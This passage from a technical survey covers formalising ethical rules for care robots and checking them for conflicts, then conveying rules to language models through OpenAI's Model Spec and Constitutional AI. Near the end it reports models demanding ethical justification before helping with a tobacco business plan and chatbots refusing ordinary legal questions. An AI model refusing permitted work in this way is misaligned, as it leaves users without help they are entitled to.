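| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `when Refusal and not medicineCritical` | The user has refused something like a vitamin tablet |
| `then CountRefusal` | The robot adds one to its count |
| `unless attempts >= 10` | The exception applies once the count has reached ten |
| `then CallAndReset` | The robot calls support and sets the count back to zero |

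The English rule forbids the robot to give the medicine, but the coded rule only requires it to count the refusal. The robot could therefore give the man his vitamin anyway and still comply. The designers need to add a separate ban and decide how long it lasts, since he may change his mind. They also need a separate event for giving medicine, because the existing one combines it with calling support.

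The second difference is that the robot may call support at the eleventh refusal instead of the tenth. This happens if the count starts at zero and the robot checks it before adding the new refusal, because the count is still nine at the tenth refusal.

Finally, the English version counts consecutive refusals, but in the code only a call to support resets the count. A man who refused one tablet a month and took all the others would reach ten within a year. A rule that resets the count whenever he takes the medicine would fix this, if the software that supplies the count doesn't already do so. A nurse who read the code might miss all three problems, so the designers should also show her what the robot would do over a few imaginary weeks of refusals.

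### What the robot has to measure

Every condition in a rule needs something that the robot can detect or look up:

| Words in the English rules | Formal version | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuses" | An event | Speech recognition, and a decision on whether silence or a turned head counts |
| "Critical" | True or false | A label for each medicine, set by a doctor or pharmacist for this patient |
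| "Urgent" | Low, medium or high | Another label for each medicine |
| "Immediately" | Within one minute | A clock |
| "Several days in a row" | Ten refusals | A counter |
| "Highly distressed" | True or false | An estimate from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice |

The last row comes from the rule about opening the curtains for an undressed user, and the others from the medication case. Some of the translations change the meaning. "Several days in a row" in Townsend and colleagues' diagram of the decision became ten refusals in the rule. A user can reach ten refusals on the fourth day if the robot offers a tablet three times a day, but needs ten days if it offers one a day.

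Distress is harder because the robot has to infer it. A true-or-false measure always returns an answer, even when the estimate behind it is little better than a guess. The designers could use a scale of "no", "unclear" and "yes" instead, and have the robot phone a nurse when the answer is unclear.

They also have to decide how long an answer remains valid. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes its sensor data in fractions of a second. It would be unbearable if the robot asked for consent at every update, but if it asked only once a month, it could miss that someone had changed their mind.

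### Why the order of exceptions matters

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate SLEEC rules into classical logic so that standard reasoning software can work out what the robot must do. They begin with the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add that she may join remotely from there, without contradiction. The sentence therefore only covers the case in which she is somewhere else. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", it has the form

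*A* unless *B* = (¬*B* → *A*)

A robot also needs to know what to do when the exception applies, which is why the English form of a SLEEC rule adds "in which case". With ∧ for "and", the full form is

*A* unless *B*, in which case *C* = (¬*B* → *A*) ∧ (*B* → *C*)

Troquard and colleagues apply this to the curtains rule, where the first exception is for an undressed user and the second is for a highly distressed one. They place each exception inside the one before it, so distress counts only if the user is undressed. They ran the rule in two logic programming languages, and both programs produced the right obligations in the cases tested.

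Calinescu and colleagues read a series of exceptions differently. In their version, the last exception whose condition is true decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones are true. The two readings agree on the curtains rule as written, but not if somebody swaps its exceptions:

| User who asks for open curtains | Original order, both readings | Swapped, nested reading | Swapped, last true exception decides |
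|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Open | Closed | Closed |

Swapping the two exceptions reverses the robot's response to every undressed user under the nested reading, and makes the exception for distress useless under the other reading.

The same text can also produce different behavior in different systems. One of the drone's rules is to sound the alarm when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) use the nested reading, so their drone has to sound the alarm at 40°C with nobody nearby. Under Calinescu and colleagues' reading, it doesn't have to do anything.

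The difference could be dangerous for a care robot. Suppose the designers add low blood sugar as a final exception to the rule for critical medicines, to make the robot withhold insulin. This works if the last true exception decides. Under the nested reading, the robot considers low blood sugar only if the urgency is also low. Townsend and colleagues give insulin as an example of a medicine under the one-minute rule, so the robot would inject a man whose blood sugar was too low. The designers can avoid relying on either reading by putting "blood sugar is not low" in the "when" line and banning the injection in a separate rule.

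Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is less of a problem for a robot that has the current value of every measure and whose rules require definite actions, since it only has to find which line of each rule applies. A bigger limitation for medicines is that the translation doesn't represent time, so it can show that the robot must give an inhaler but not by when. Yaman and colleagues handle time limits by translating the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time.

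### Letting a planner weigh the norms

In SLEEC, designers must write down a response to each conflict they foresee. Alternatively, they can give the robot weighted norms and let planning software find the least bad course of action. Kasenberg and Scheutz do this for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018).

They write each norm in linear temporal logic, as in their method for inferring weights from behavior. One norm is that the rooms are always clean, and another is that the robot doesn't talk to a person until that person has stopped talking. The planner also uses a Markov decision process, a model of the robot's world that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result.

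No plan can keep the rooms always clean, because people make messes and the robot has to recharge. If the planner only looked for plans that satisfied every norm, it would find none, and it couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for one time step at a cost equal to the norm's weight. The total cost of a plan is

cost = Σ 0.99ᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

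where Σ means adding up over all the steps, starting from *t* = 0. The factor 0.99 makes each suspension count 1% less for every step it lies in the future. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost.

In one scenario, the robot has two norms: to keep the rooms clean (weight 1) and to avoid damage to itself (weight 200). It finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting suspends the cleaning norm three times, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701. The penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200, so the robot waits. If someone makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot cleans it without a specific rule for doing so.

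Kasenberg and Scheutz then replace the puddle with broken glass and add a norm against letting people get hurt, with a weight of 40,000. A person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

A similar planner could decide whether a robot should give medicine to a man who refuses it. Suppose the robot has a norm against giving medicine to someone who refuses it (weight 50) and a norm against leaving a critical dose overdue (weight 1 for each hour, with each later hour discounted by a further factor of 0.99). If a nurse will arrive in three hours and persuade the man, the penalty for waiting is 2.97, so the robot waits. If nobody is coming and he will never agree, the penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100,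 so the robot overrides his refusal at once.

With these weights, the robot would wait for a nurse who was up to 68 hours away. Any nurse could say that this is far too long to go without insulin, even though few could judge whether 50 to 1 is the right ratio.

The discount also affects the result, because with hourly steps a harm three days away counts about half as much as the same harm now. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, but they need the discount to keep the total penalty for an endless violation finite.

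The method also has practical limits. At every step the planner can keep or suspend each norm, which gives 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for 20. The robot must also know probabilities in advance, such as the chance that the man will change his mind in the next hour. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in four simulated scenarios with at most four norms. For a care robot with a few known conflicts, SLEEC rules are easier for a nurse to check. A planner is more useful when the best response depends on what is likely to happen next.

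### Specific, later and higher norms

SLEEC puts the exceptions within a rule in order, but its grammar has no way to rank one rule above another. Programmers who need to settle conflicts between separate norms often borrow three tie-breakers from law:

- The more specific norm prevails (*lex specialis*).
- The later norm prevails (*lex posterior*).
- The norm from the higher authority prevails (*lex superior*).

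*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) examines the first two using a logic of obligations. It considers one speaker whose instructions change over time. In this logic, a ban on an action covers every specific form of it, so a ban on cooking vegetables includes a ban on cooking peppers. But any form of an action satisfies an obligation to do it, so someone who must cook doesn't have to cook vegetables.

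Suppose your sister says that you must cook on Monday and that you can't cook vegetables. You can obey both rules by cooking something else, even though the specific ban seems to override the general instruction. Olson and colleagues conclude that the principle "the more specific norm prevails" is misleading, because such cases contain no conflict for it to resolve.

In a real conflict, the outcome depends on the order of the instructions. If your sister first bans you from cooking vegetables and then tells you to help cook them, the later instruction creates an exception and the rest of the ban stays in force. If she gives the ban second, it cancels her earlier instruction completely, even though that instruction was more specific. Olson and colleagues prove that their logic gives these results, but the proof relies on their assumptions about how bans and obligations spread.

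It also doesn't show what a speaker meant. Suppose a man tells the robot to give him his inhaler whenever he has an asthma attack, and a week later says "don't give me any medicine". Under "the later norm prevails", the robot would withhold the inhaler. But he may have been thinking only of his vitamins, so the robot should remind him of the earlier instruction and ask whether it still applies.

Olson and colleagues list the tie-breaker about authority without analyzing it, and leave conflicts between different people to future work. For a care robot that takes instructions from a patient, a nurse and a daughter, "the later norm prevails" would favor whoever spoke last. The designers first need to decide whose instructions count on which subjects, and then apply the recency tie-breaker only to instructions from the same person.

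### Checking the design before deployment

A robot may break even a well-written rule. Engineers can check for this before they build the robot by describing its control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. A tool translates both the diagram and the SLEEC rules into tock-CSP. A model checker then searches the behavior the diagram allows for a sequence of events that breaks a rule.

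Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a care robot that helps a person with mild impairments cook pasta. One of its rules is to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree to the call. Their example includes a design mistake, in which the engineers have the robot give priority to its current task over an emergency. The checker returns a sequence in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients:

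| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects a person on the floor |
| 3 | It stops fetching ingredients |
| 5 | The person agrees to the call, and the robot calls emergency support |

The call comes a minute late, so the engineers have to change the design to let a fall interrupt the cooking immediately. Testing a real robot might not have revealed the problem if nobody had thought to stage a fall during the cooking. Once the design passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from the same model.

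But the check covers only the model. The four minutes start when the robot detects the fall, not when the person falls. If the camera misses him behind a table, the robot can obey the rule while he lies there all night. So engineers have to test separately how reliably the robot detects every event and measure named in its rules.

### Enforcing and revising rules while the robot runs

Engineers can also have a separate program apply the rules while the robot operates. De Sanctis and colleagues divide this program into a monitor, an enforcer and an executor. If a man refuses a vitamin, the monitor turns the sound of his voice into the facts "refusal" and "not critical". The enforcer applies the rules to these facts and produces an obligation, such as counting the refusal. The executor turns the obligation into commands for the robot.

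Calinescu and colleagues propose similar guardrails, which would block or require actions according to the SLEEC rules. They also propose training the robot on examples that show when an action is and isn't allowed. Because the guardrails are separate from the rest of the software, engineers could change a rule about consent without retraining the whole robot. In De Sanctis and colleagues' design, engineers can load revised rules while the system is running.

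There is little evidence so far about how well these methods work. Townsend and colleagues' 2025 medication rules are examples that have not been tested on a robot. De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrate their 2026 process on the drone but don't report how many violations it prevents or how quickly it reacts. Calinescu and colleagues describe their guardrails but don't measure their effect. Speed matters most for irreversible actions. An enforcer that reacts only after the situation changes could call for help after a wrong injection but couldn't remove the insulin, so the robot should need the enforcer's approval before it injects anything.

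Revising a rule can also invalidate the earlier check of the robot's design. If a family asks for a call within one minute of a fall instead of within four, a robot that passed the old check may be too slow. De Sanctis and colleagues' process sends revised rules back through formal analysis. Engineers should also check the robot's design against the revised rules before loading them. Calinescu and colleagues want robots to adapt to a new user's norms by themselves, but consider it an open problem how a robot could do this and keep the guarantees from the original check.

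## Checking the rules for contradictions and gaps

A nurse, a lawyer and a patient can each write a sensible rule for a robot that then can't obey all three at once. Sometimes this happens because they disagree, and sometimes because nobody considered that two events could happen on the same evening. Engineers can use software to search the rules for these conflicts before they build the robot. They can also count the situations that the rules don't cover.

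### Four faults

The software looks for four faults, which Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define in terms of the sequences of events that the rules allow. Applied to the refused medicine, they are:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can reach a point where it will break a rule whatever it does | It must phone within ten minutes of a refusal, but must not phone anyone at night |
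| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow any new behavior | "Phone within an hour" alongside "phone within ten minutes" |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | It gives the man a vitamin he has refused |
| Over-restriction | The robot can't do part of its job without breaking a rule | It must deliver a bedtime dose but must not enter the bedroom |

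The insufficiency in the table is the one in Townsend and colleagues' coded rule for non-critical medicines.

Some conflicts arise every time a rule applies. Others are harder to spot because they arise only after a particular series of events. Over-restriction can also be hard to spot when it comes from time limits. In one example from Feng, Townsend and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. Its designers want it to stay with the user for half an hour, but under these rules it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

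A redundant rule does no immediate harm, but it can cause a conflict later if someone changes one version and forgets the other.

To check for insufficiency or over-restriction, people first have to write down what the robot must never do and what it must be able to do. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) suggest recording human values as goals alongside the system's practical goals, then deriving the rules from both. They tried this on a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

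### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate two of the faults with ALMI, the care robot that helps a person cook pasta. Two of its rules are about calling emergency support:

- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call within two minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when the user is on the floor, call within four minutes, unless the user doesn't agree, in which case don't call for four minutes.

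The paper's table of rules gives four minutes for the ban on calling, but its text says three. The timeline uses the table's figure:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and doesn't agree to a call | No call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | A call by minute 3, but still no call until minute 4 |
| 3 | The deadline for the smoke call arrives | The robot must break one of the rules |
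| 4 | The ban ends | A call is now a minute late |

Suppose the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the call is due *d* minutes after the alarm, and the ban lasts *b* minutes. The rules conflict if

*a* + *d* ≤ *b*

With a two-minute deadline and a four-minute ban, this happens whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. With a three-minute ban, it happens only if the alarm sounds in the first minute.

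Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which would always leave the robot at least a minute to call if the alarm sounds after the fall.

The other fault affects a user who is unconscious. He can't agree to anything, so the robot treats him as someone who doesn't agree and must not call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call for him. Strictly, the ban ends after four minutes and the robot may then call, but the fall rule never requires it to. Their repaired rule corrects both faults:

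| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `when HumanOnFloor` | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| `then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` | It calls for help |
| `unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)` | The exception applies only if he responds and doesn't agree |
| `then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute` | The robot doesn't call for one minute |

The robot now needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

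The repair still leaves a conflict if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, so the robot must call by minute 2. At minute 1½, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. The ban lasts until minute 2½, so the robot can't call in time. The designers could avoid this by applying the ban only if no alarm is sounding when the user falls. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe the robot's guardrails, but the repaired rule doesn't include that priority.

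The rules also have a gap. In Feng, Townsend and colleagues' version of the language, the robot checks a rule's conditions when the triggering event occurs. If the user refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, no rule requires a call unless the robot registers the fall again. A checker could find this problem only if someone had listed it as an outcome to prevent.

### How the two checkers work

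*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a checker that compares rules two at a time, using the robot that helps people dress. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them while the user is undressed. The checker translates both rules into tock-CSP, the language with a "tock" for each unit of time, and searches for a point at which nothing can happen next. It finds one when an undressed user has made the request and three tocks have passed. No further tock can occur until the curtains open, and they can't open while the user is undressed.

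The program finds redundant rules by checking whether two rules together allow exactly the same behavior as one of them alone. If they do, the other rule is redundant.

A set of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so nine rules have 36 pairs and 200 rules have 19,900. The program skips pairs that have no events or measures in common. Getir Yaman and colleagues estimate that checking 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes on a laptop. They found four conflicts and two redundancies in the dressing robot's nine rules, and one conflict and seven redundancies in seven rules for a firefighting drone.

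Comparing rules in pairs can miss faults that involve three rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, a second requires it to signal as soon as it gets the request, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of signaling. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues' checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, therefore considers the whole set at once. It translates the rules into logic and asks a solver whether any sequence of events meets certain conditions:

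| Fault | The solver looks for a sequence that | The fault exists if the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | Obeys all the rules and triggers this one | Proves there is none |
| Redundancy | Obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | Proves there is none |
| Over-restriction | Obeys all the rules and includes the desired behavior | Proves there is none |
| Insufficiency | Obeys all the rules and includes the unwanted behavior | Finds one |

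To find conflicts that depend on earlier events, the solver searches for a history in which a rule applies but bans stop the robot from complying at every moment when it could otherwise do so. The conflicts it reports this way are real, but it can miss others, so a search that finds none doesn't prove that the rules are free of such conflicts.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman, 2024) explains that engineers should repair conflicts first because conflicts can hide other faults. If a smoke alarm always forced the robot to break a rule, no sequence of events that obeyed the rules could include a smoke alarm. The solver would then report that the rules prevented every harm that could follow an alarm.

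### What the checks found

The main test of LEGOS-SLEEC covered nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot and a program that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for the systems. They reviewed the rules by hand before Feng, Townsend and colleagues ran the checker, which took less than a minute per system.

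The check found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 over-restrictions and 38 insufficiencies. That is 68 faults in total, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed another six insufficiencies as false alarms. None of the conflicts arose every time a rule applied. Each involved two or three rules and depended on only a few of the system's measures, so the manual review understandably missed them.

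The stakeholders sometimes needed a long discussion to decide whether an insufficiency was real. For example, they had to decide whether a patient should be able to disconnect the sensors monitoring his health. The software can show that the rules allow this, but people have to decide whether it is wrong.

The stakeholders made 60% of the repairs by adding a rule, 23% by refining an existing rule, 10% by deleting one and 7% by merging rules. A new rule can create new conflicts, so they would need to run the checker again after each round of repairs.

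The stakeholders found the explanations helpful, but they were also co-authors of the paper. Feng, Townsend and colleagues kept the stakeholders separate from the people who developed the method. They had no comparison group.

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) improved the tool's explanations in *LEGOS-SLEEC*. When the old version reported a conflict, it listed the value of every measure. For the driver-monitoring system, it listed all 21, although people used no more than three. The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. It also has an editor that completes rules as people type.

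A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each tried both versions, with different systems for each. In total, they needed 43% less time to understand and repair conflicts with the new version, and 52% less for insufficiencies. All four were faster, but that is too few people for a reliable estimate, and the editor may account for part of the gain. The new version also lists rules that might be relevant to an insufficiency. This helped when it listed three rules, but a list of nine was little better than reading the whole set.

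Kolyakov and colleagues also give a different total for the earlier test, 40 faults in 233 rules, so the exact number of faults is uncertain.

### What language models added

Both checkers treat the names of events as labels without meaning. If one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning, the checkers treat these as two unrelated actions. In the medication rules, the robot's `GiveAndCall` action includes calling support. If a daughter adds a ban on `CallSupport` at night, the checkers won't detect the conflict unless someone specifies how the two actions are related.

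Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman had GPT-4 propose such relationships, for example that two events can't happen together or that one implies the other. A program removed proposals that contradicted each other, and people reviewed the rest. Across the same nine systems, the reviewers accepted 53 of the 103 proposals. They rejected eight out of nine for the driver-monitoring system, the model's worst result, and 19 out of 25 for a driverless car.

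With the accepted relationships included, the checker found 13 new faults (six conflicts and seven redundancies), all of which the reviewers considered genuine. Reviewing the proposals took 4 to 30 minutes per system. This review is essential because a false relationship could make the checker report a conflict that doesn't exist or miss a real fault.

In another experiment, a lawyer and a doctor followed a structured process to write 57 rules for Casper, a robot for people with dementia, and checked them by hand. The software later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who used the software while they worked wrote 26 rules for the same robot and ended up with no faults. Using the software took at least twice as long. The software probably helped, but the second pair's list was also shorter, which left fewer chances for conflict, and the two pairs had different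 backgrounds.

Language models can also explain faults. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses one to translate the pairwise checker's output into ordinary language. A lawyer could then read that an undressed user had asked for open curtains, rather than interpret a row of tocks. A wrong explanation could lead her to change the wrong rule, so an engineer should compare each explanation with the original output.

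### Measuring coverage

To find situations that nobody considered, designers can list every combination of the factors. Five yes-or-no factors give 2⁵ = 32 situations. For a refused medicine, the questions might be:

- Is the medicine critical?
- Does the man need it within the hour?
- Is he confused?
- Would the dose be unsafe now, for example because his blood sugar is low?
- Has he refused at least ten times in a row?

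A non-critical medicine isn't one he needs within the hour, so eight combinations make no sense and 24 remain. Suppose the interviews have produced three rules so far:

| Situation | Number | What the rules say |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is unsafe now | 12 | Withhold it and tell the nurse |
| Safe, critical and needed within the hour | 4 | Phone the nurse at once |
| Safe and not critical, and he understands | 2 | Accept the refusal, but phone at the tenth |
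| Safe and critical, but can wait | 4 | Nothing |
| Safe and not critical, but he is confused | 2 | Nothing |

The rules give an answer in 18 of the 24 situations, but an answer counts toward coverage only if informants accept it. Suppose nurses accept all 18 answers, but patients reject two of them because they object to phoning the nurse about a man who understands what he is refusing. Coverage is then 75% for the nurses (18 of 24) and 67% for the patients (16 of 24). The designers should report both figures, because an average would hide the disagreement.

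The six situations without a rule raise two questions for the informants. What should the robot do about a critical medicine that can wait, and what should it do when a confused man refuses something minor? The interviewer should then ask whether the answers change at the tenth refusal, and whether confusion matters for the critical medicine.

Some situations are much more common than others. If a confused man refuses his vitamins every morning, the last row of the table could account for most of the refusals the robot encounters. Designers can weight each situation by how often they expect it to occur, but they should also list the dangerous gaps separately, since a rare gap hardly affects the percentage.

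Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 possible situations, and 20 give more than a million. A program can still find the situations that no rule covers, but informants can review only a sample of the answers the rules give. If the informants accept the answers in all of 60 situations drawn at random, the designers can be about 95% confident that the informants would accept at least 95% of all the answers. If the true acceptance rate were below 95%, the chance of 60 acceptances in a row would be less than 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

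Each combination describes a single moment, so the list would not show the conflict between a smoke alarm and a later fall. Designers need the checkers to find faults that depend on timing.

### What to do when no rule applies

In SLEEC, a robot may do anything it is able to do if no rule applies. In the last row of the table, it could force the vitamin on the confused man without breaking a rule. The designers therefore need a default rule for every situation that the other rules don't cover.

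A sensible default is to avoid anything irreversible and ask a person. The robot could hold back the medicine, explain why, and phone the nurse. If she doesn't answer, it should try the next person on a list, and call emergency services if the man is in danger. If a new medicine has no label, the robot should treat it as critical when deciding whom to phone, but shouldn't give it by force.

Designers should count the default rule separately when they measure coverage. Otherwise, a robot whose only rule was "phone the nurse" would count as covering every situation. A nurse who gets 20 calls a night about vitamins may stop answering, so if one gap produces many calls, the designers should ask informants for a specific rule to fill it.

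### Exceptions that never end

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Turing's example was a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. A driver might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision could cause a new difficulty later. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) explains that this is a problem for engineers because they need complete requirements before they can verify a system, and behavior that is obviously reasonable to people is very hard to write down as requirements.

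The coverage table doesn't solve this problem, because it includes only the factors somebody listed. If a man refuses a tablet while his kitchen is on fire, the situation still fits one of the table's rows, and the robot may accept his refusal and count it. The default doesn't help either, since a rule already applies.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raised a deeper objection. A prima facie duty, as Ross understood it, always counts in favor of an action. Dancy argued that a factor can count in favor of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if you learn that he stole it from a library. Dancy concluded that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, a view known as particularism.

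The same thing can happen with a refusal. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells his nurses, while he is well, that refusing his tablets is the first sign of an episode and that he wants them to step in when it happens. His refusal is then a reason to call the nurse, although a refusal is normally a reason to leave him alone. A single weight fitted to both kinds of case could be near zero, and the designers might wrongly conclude that refusals don't matter.

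The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that Dancy's observation about reasons is compatible with general principles, because a principle can state when a factor switches between counting for an action and counting against it. The designers could, for example, add an exception for a patient who has left advance instructions. A particularist would answer that the list of exceptions is endless. That may be true of morality as a whole, but a medication robot handles a small range of situations, so a list that covers most of them is a more realistic goal.

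Other critics reply that the factor only seems to count for an action in one case and against it in another because it is described too crudely. Perhaps the relevant factor is whether the refusal expresses what the man really wants, and this always favors respecting it. The reply is plausible as philosophy but less useful for a robot, which can hear "no" but can't directly detect what he really wants. The robot has to rely on signs of what he wants, and the same sign can still favor respecting the refusal in one case and count against it in another.

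Even if Dancy is right, the robot needs instructions. He would replace principles with a person of good judgment who looks closely at each case, and the closest the robot can come to that is phoning such a person. Particularism is therefore a good reason to keep people available and to look for cases where a factor reverses its effect, but it doesn't show that rules are useless for routine refusals.

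Designers still have to decide when to stop adding exceptions. Calinescu and colleagues consider this an open problem and call for formal stopping criteria. In Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman's process, people stop when they have resolved the conflicts and concerns and consider the rules comprehensive. This took one to three rounds in their experiments. Townsend and colleagues stop when another exception would no longer make them more confident in a rule. Both criteria depend on the judgment of people who have spent a long time on the same rules and may have run out of ideas.

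A stricter test would be to ask nurses and patients who had no part in writing the rules to invent situations in which the robot would do the wrong thing. If several in a row find no new factor and no serious harm, the designers have a reasonable case for stopping. They should set the number beforehand, so that they can't stop whenever it's convenient. After deployment, they should also review samples of the refusals the robot handled without calling anyone, because a missing factor can lead to a wrong decision without triggering the default.

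## Giving the rules to language models in ordinary language

A language model can act on "phone the nurse if he refuses something important" even if nobody has defined "important", so designers can give it the informants' rules in much the same words the informants used. But those words lack the fixed meanings of a formal language, so the model has to interpret each rule and decide which to follow when two conflict.

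### Instructions, training standards and decided cases

The simplest method is to put the rules in the model's instructions, which it receives along with the user's messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build products on the model) and then from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, someone who asks for realistic pirate talk implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

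Suppose a software company uses such a model to build a medication assistant for a care home:

| Conflict | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the model to report refusals of critical medicines, and a resident tells it to keep quiet about his insulin | Developers outrank users | The model reports the refusal |
| The resident asks for hourly reminders, then asks for none | The later instruction prevails at the same level | No reminders |
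| The resident pastes in an email in which his daughter demands hourly reminders | Quoted text has no authority of its own | The model doesn't have to obey the email |
| Two root rules clash | The default is inaction | The model does neither thing |

This priority order ranks people instead of duties. If the company had asked for a report of every refusal, the model would report even a skipped vitamin tablet, no matter how strongly the resident objected. The model has some discretion, because OpenAI tells it to follow the intent behind instructions and to disregard instructions it suspects are mistakes.

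Inaction is a reasonable default for root rules because most of them are bans, which a model can't break by doing nothing, but it would be a poor default for a duty to act, such as calling for help when a man needs insulin. Instructions can also get lost, because when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, possibly without the user knowing. Designers should therefore store a resident's advance instructions outside the conversation and supply them again each time.

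Designers can also use written rules as a standard for training or grading. In one common method, people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' choices then settle any conflict between rules. If they usually prefer the answer that protects the patient, the model will tend to protect patients, even if the written standard doesn't rank its rules. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a variant called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares the answers. It judged each pair by one principle drawn at random from a list, so no rule determined which principle should prevail when two conflicted.

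Decided cases can also convey the rules. The Model Spec contains short examples, usually with one answer that complies and one that doesn't. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, and the bad one first requires the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it.

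In a new conflict, the language model has to judge which decided case is most similar. A confused man's refusal of insulin resembles both a lucid man's refusal of insulin and a confused man's refusal of vitamins. If those two cases have different outcomes, the examples don't determine which similarity matters. Canavotto's model of precedent reduces this problem by recording the reason for each decision, and designers could do the same by adding a line of explanation to every example.

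### Lawyers on when a model should give advice

Inyoung Cheong and colleagues used cases to elicit rules from experts. For their 2024 study, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, they held workshops with 20 legal experts on when a language model should answer a request for legal advice. They presented realistic user questions, and the experts discussed how a model should respond and which details affected their view. The method resembles the interviews about refused medicines.

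The researchers sorted the factors into four groups:

- the user's characteristics and behavior
- the nature of the question
- what the AI system is capable of
- the effects on society

The experts also raised concerns about confidentiality, liability for wrong advice, and the laws against practicing law without a license. They preferred that a model help people find relevant information and work out what to ask, without giving a definite legal judgment. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) summarizes the guidance as limiting models to "non-opinion facts", such as what a specific law provides.

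Under that rule, a model could tell a tenant how much notice the law requires before an eviction, but not whether to fight his own eviction. The boundary is less clear if the tenant gives the date on his notice and asks whether it was early enough, because the answer is simple arithmetic but also advice about his case.

The experts know how legal advice goes wrong, but lawyers also have a professional interest in keeping others from giving it. People who can't afford a lawyer might accept more risk. *Objection Overruled!* found that lay people could tell a model's advice from a lawyer's and still favored the model's. This suggests that a workshop with tenants would have produced a different rule, though the preference doesn't make the model's advice good.

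Companies have since moved away from the lawyers' position. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tests 23 chatbots released since 2023. Early ones avoided giving legal advice, but companies have configured popular recent ones to refuse less often. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found advice that was poor and sometimes dangerous, partly because the chatbots had not asked for relevant facts. A rule about which questions to ask might therefore help more than a rule about when to refuse.

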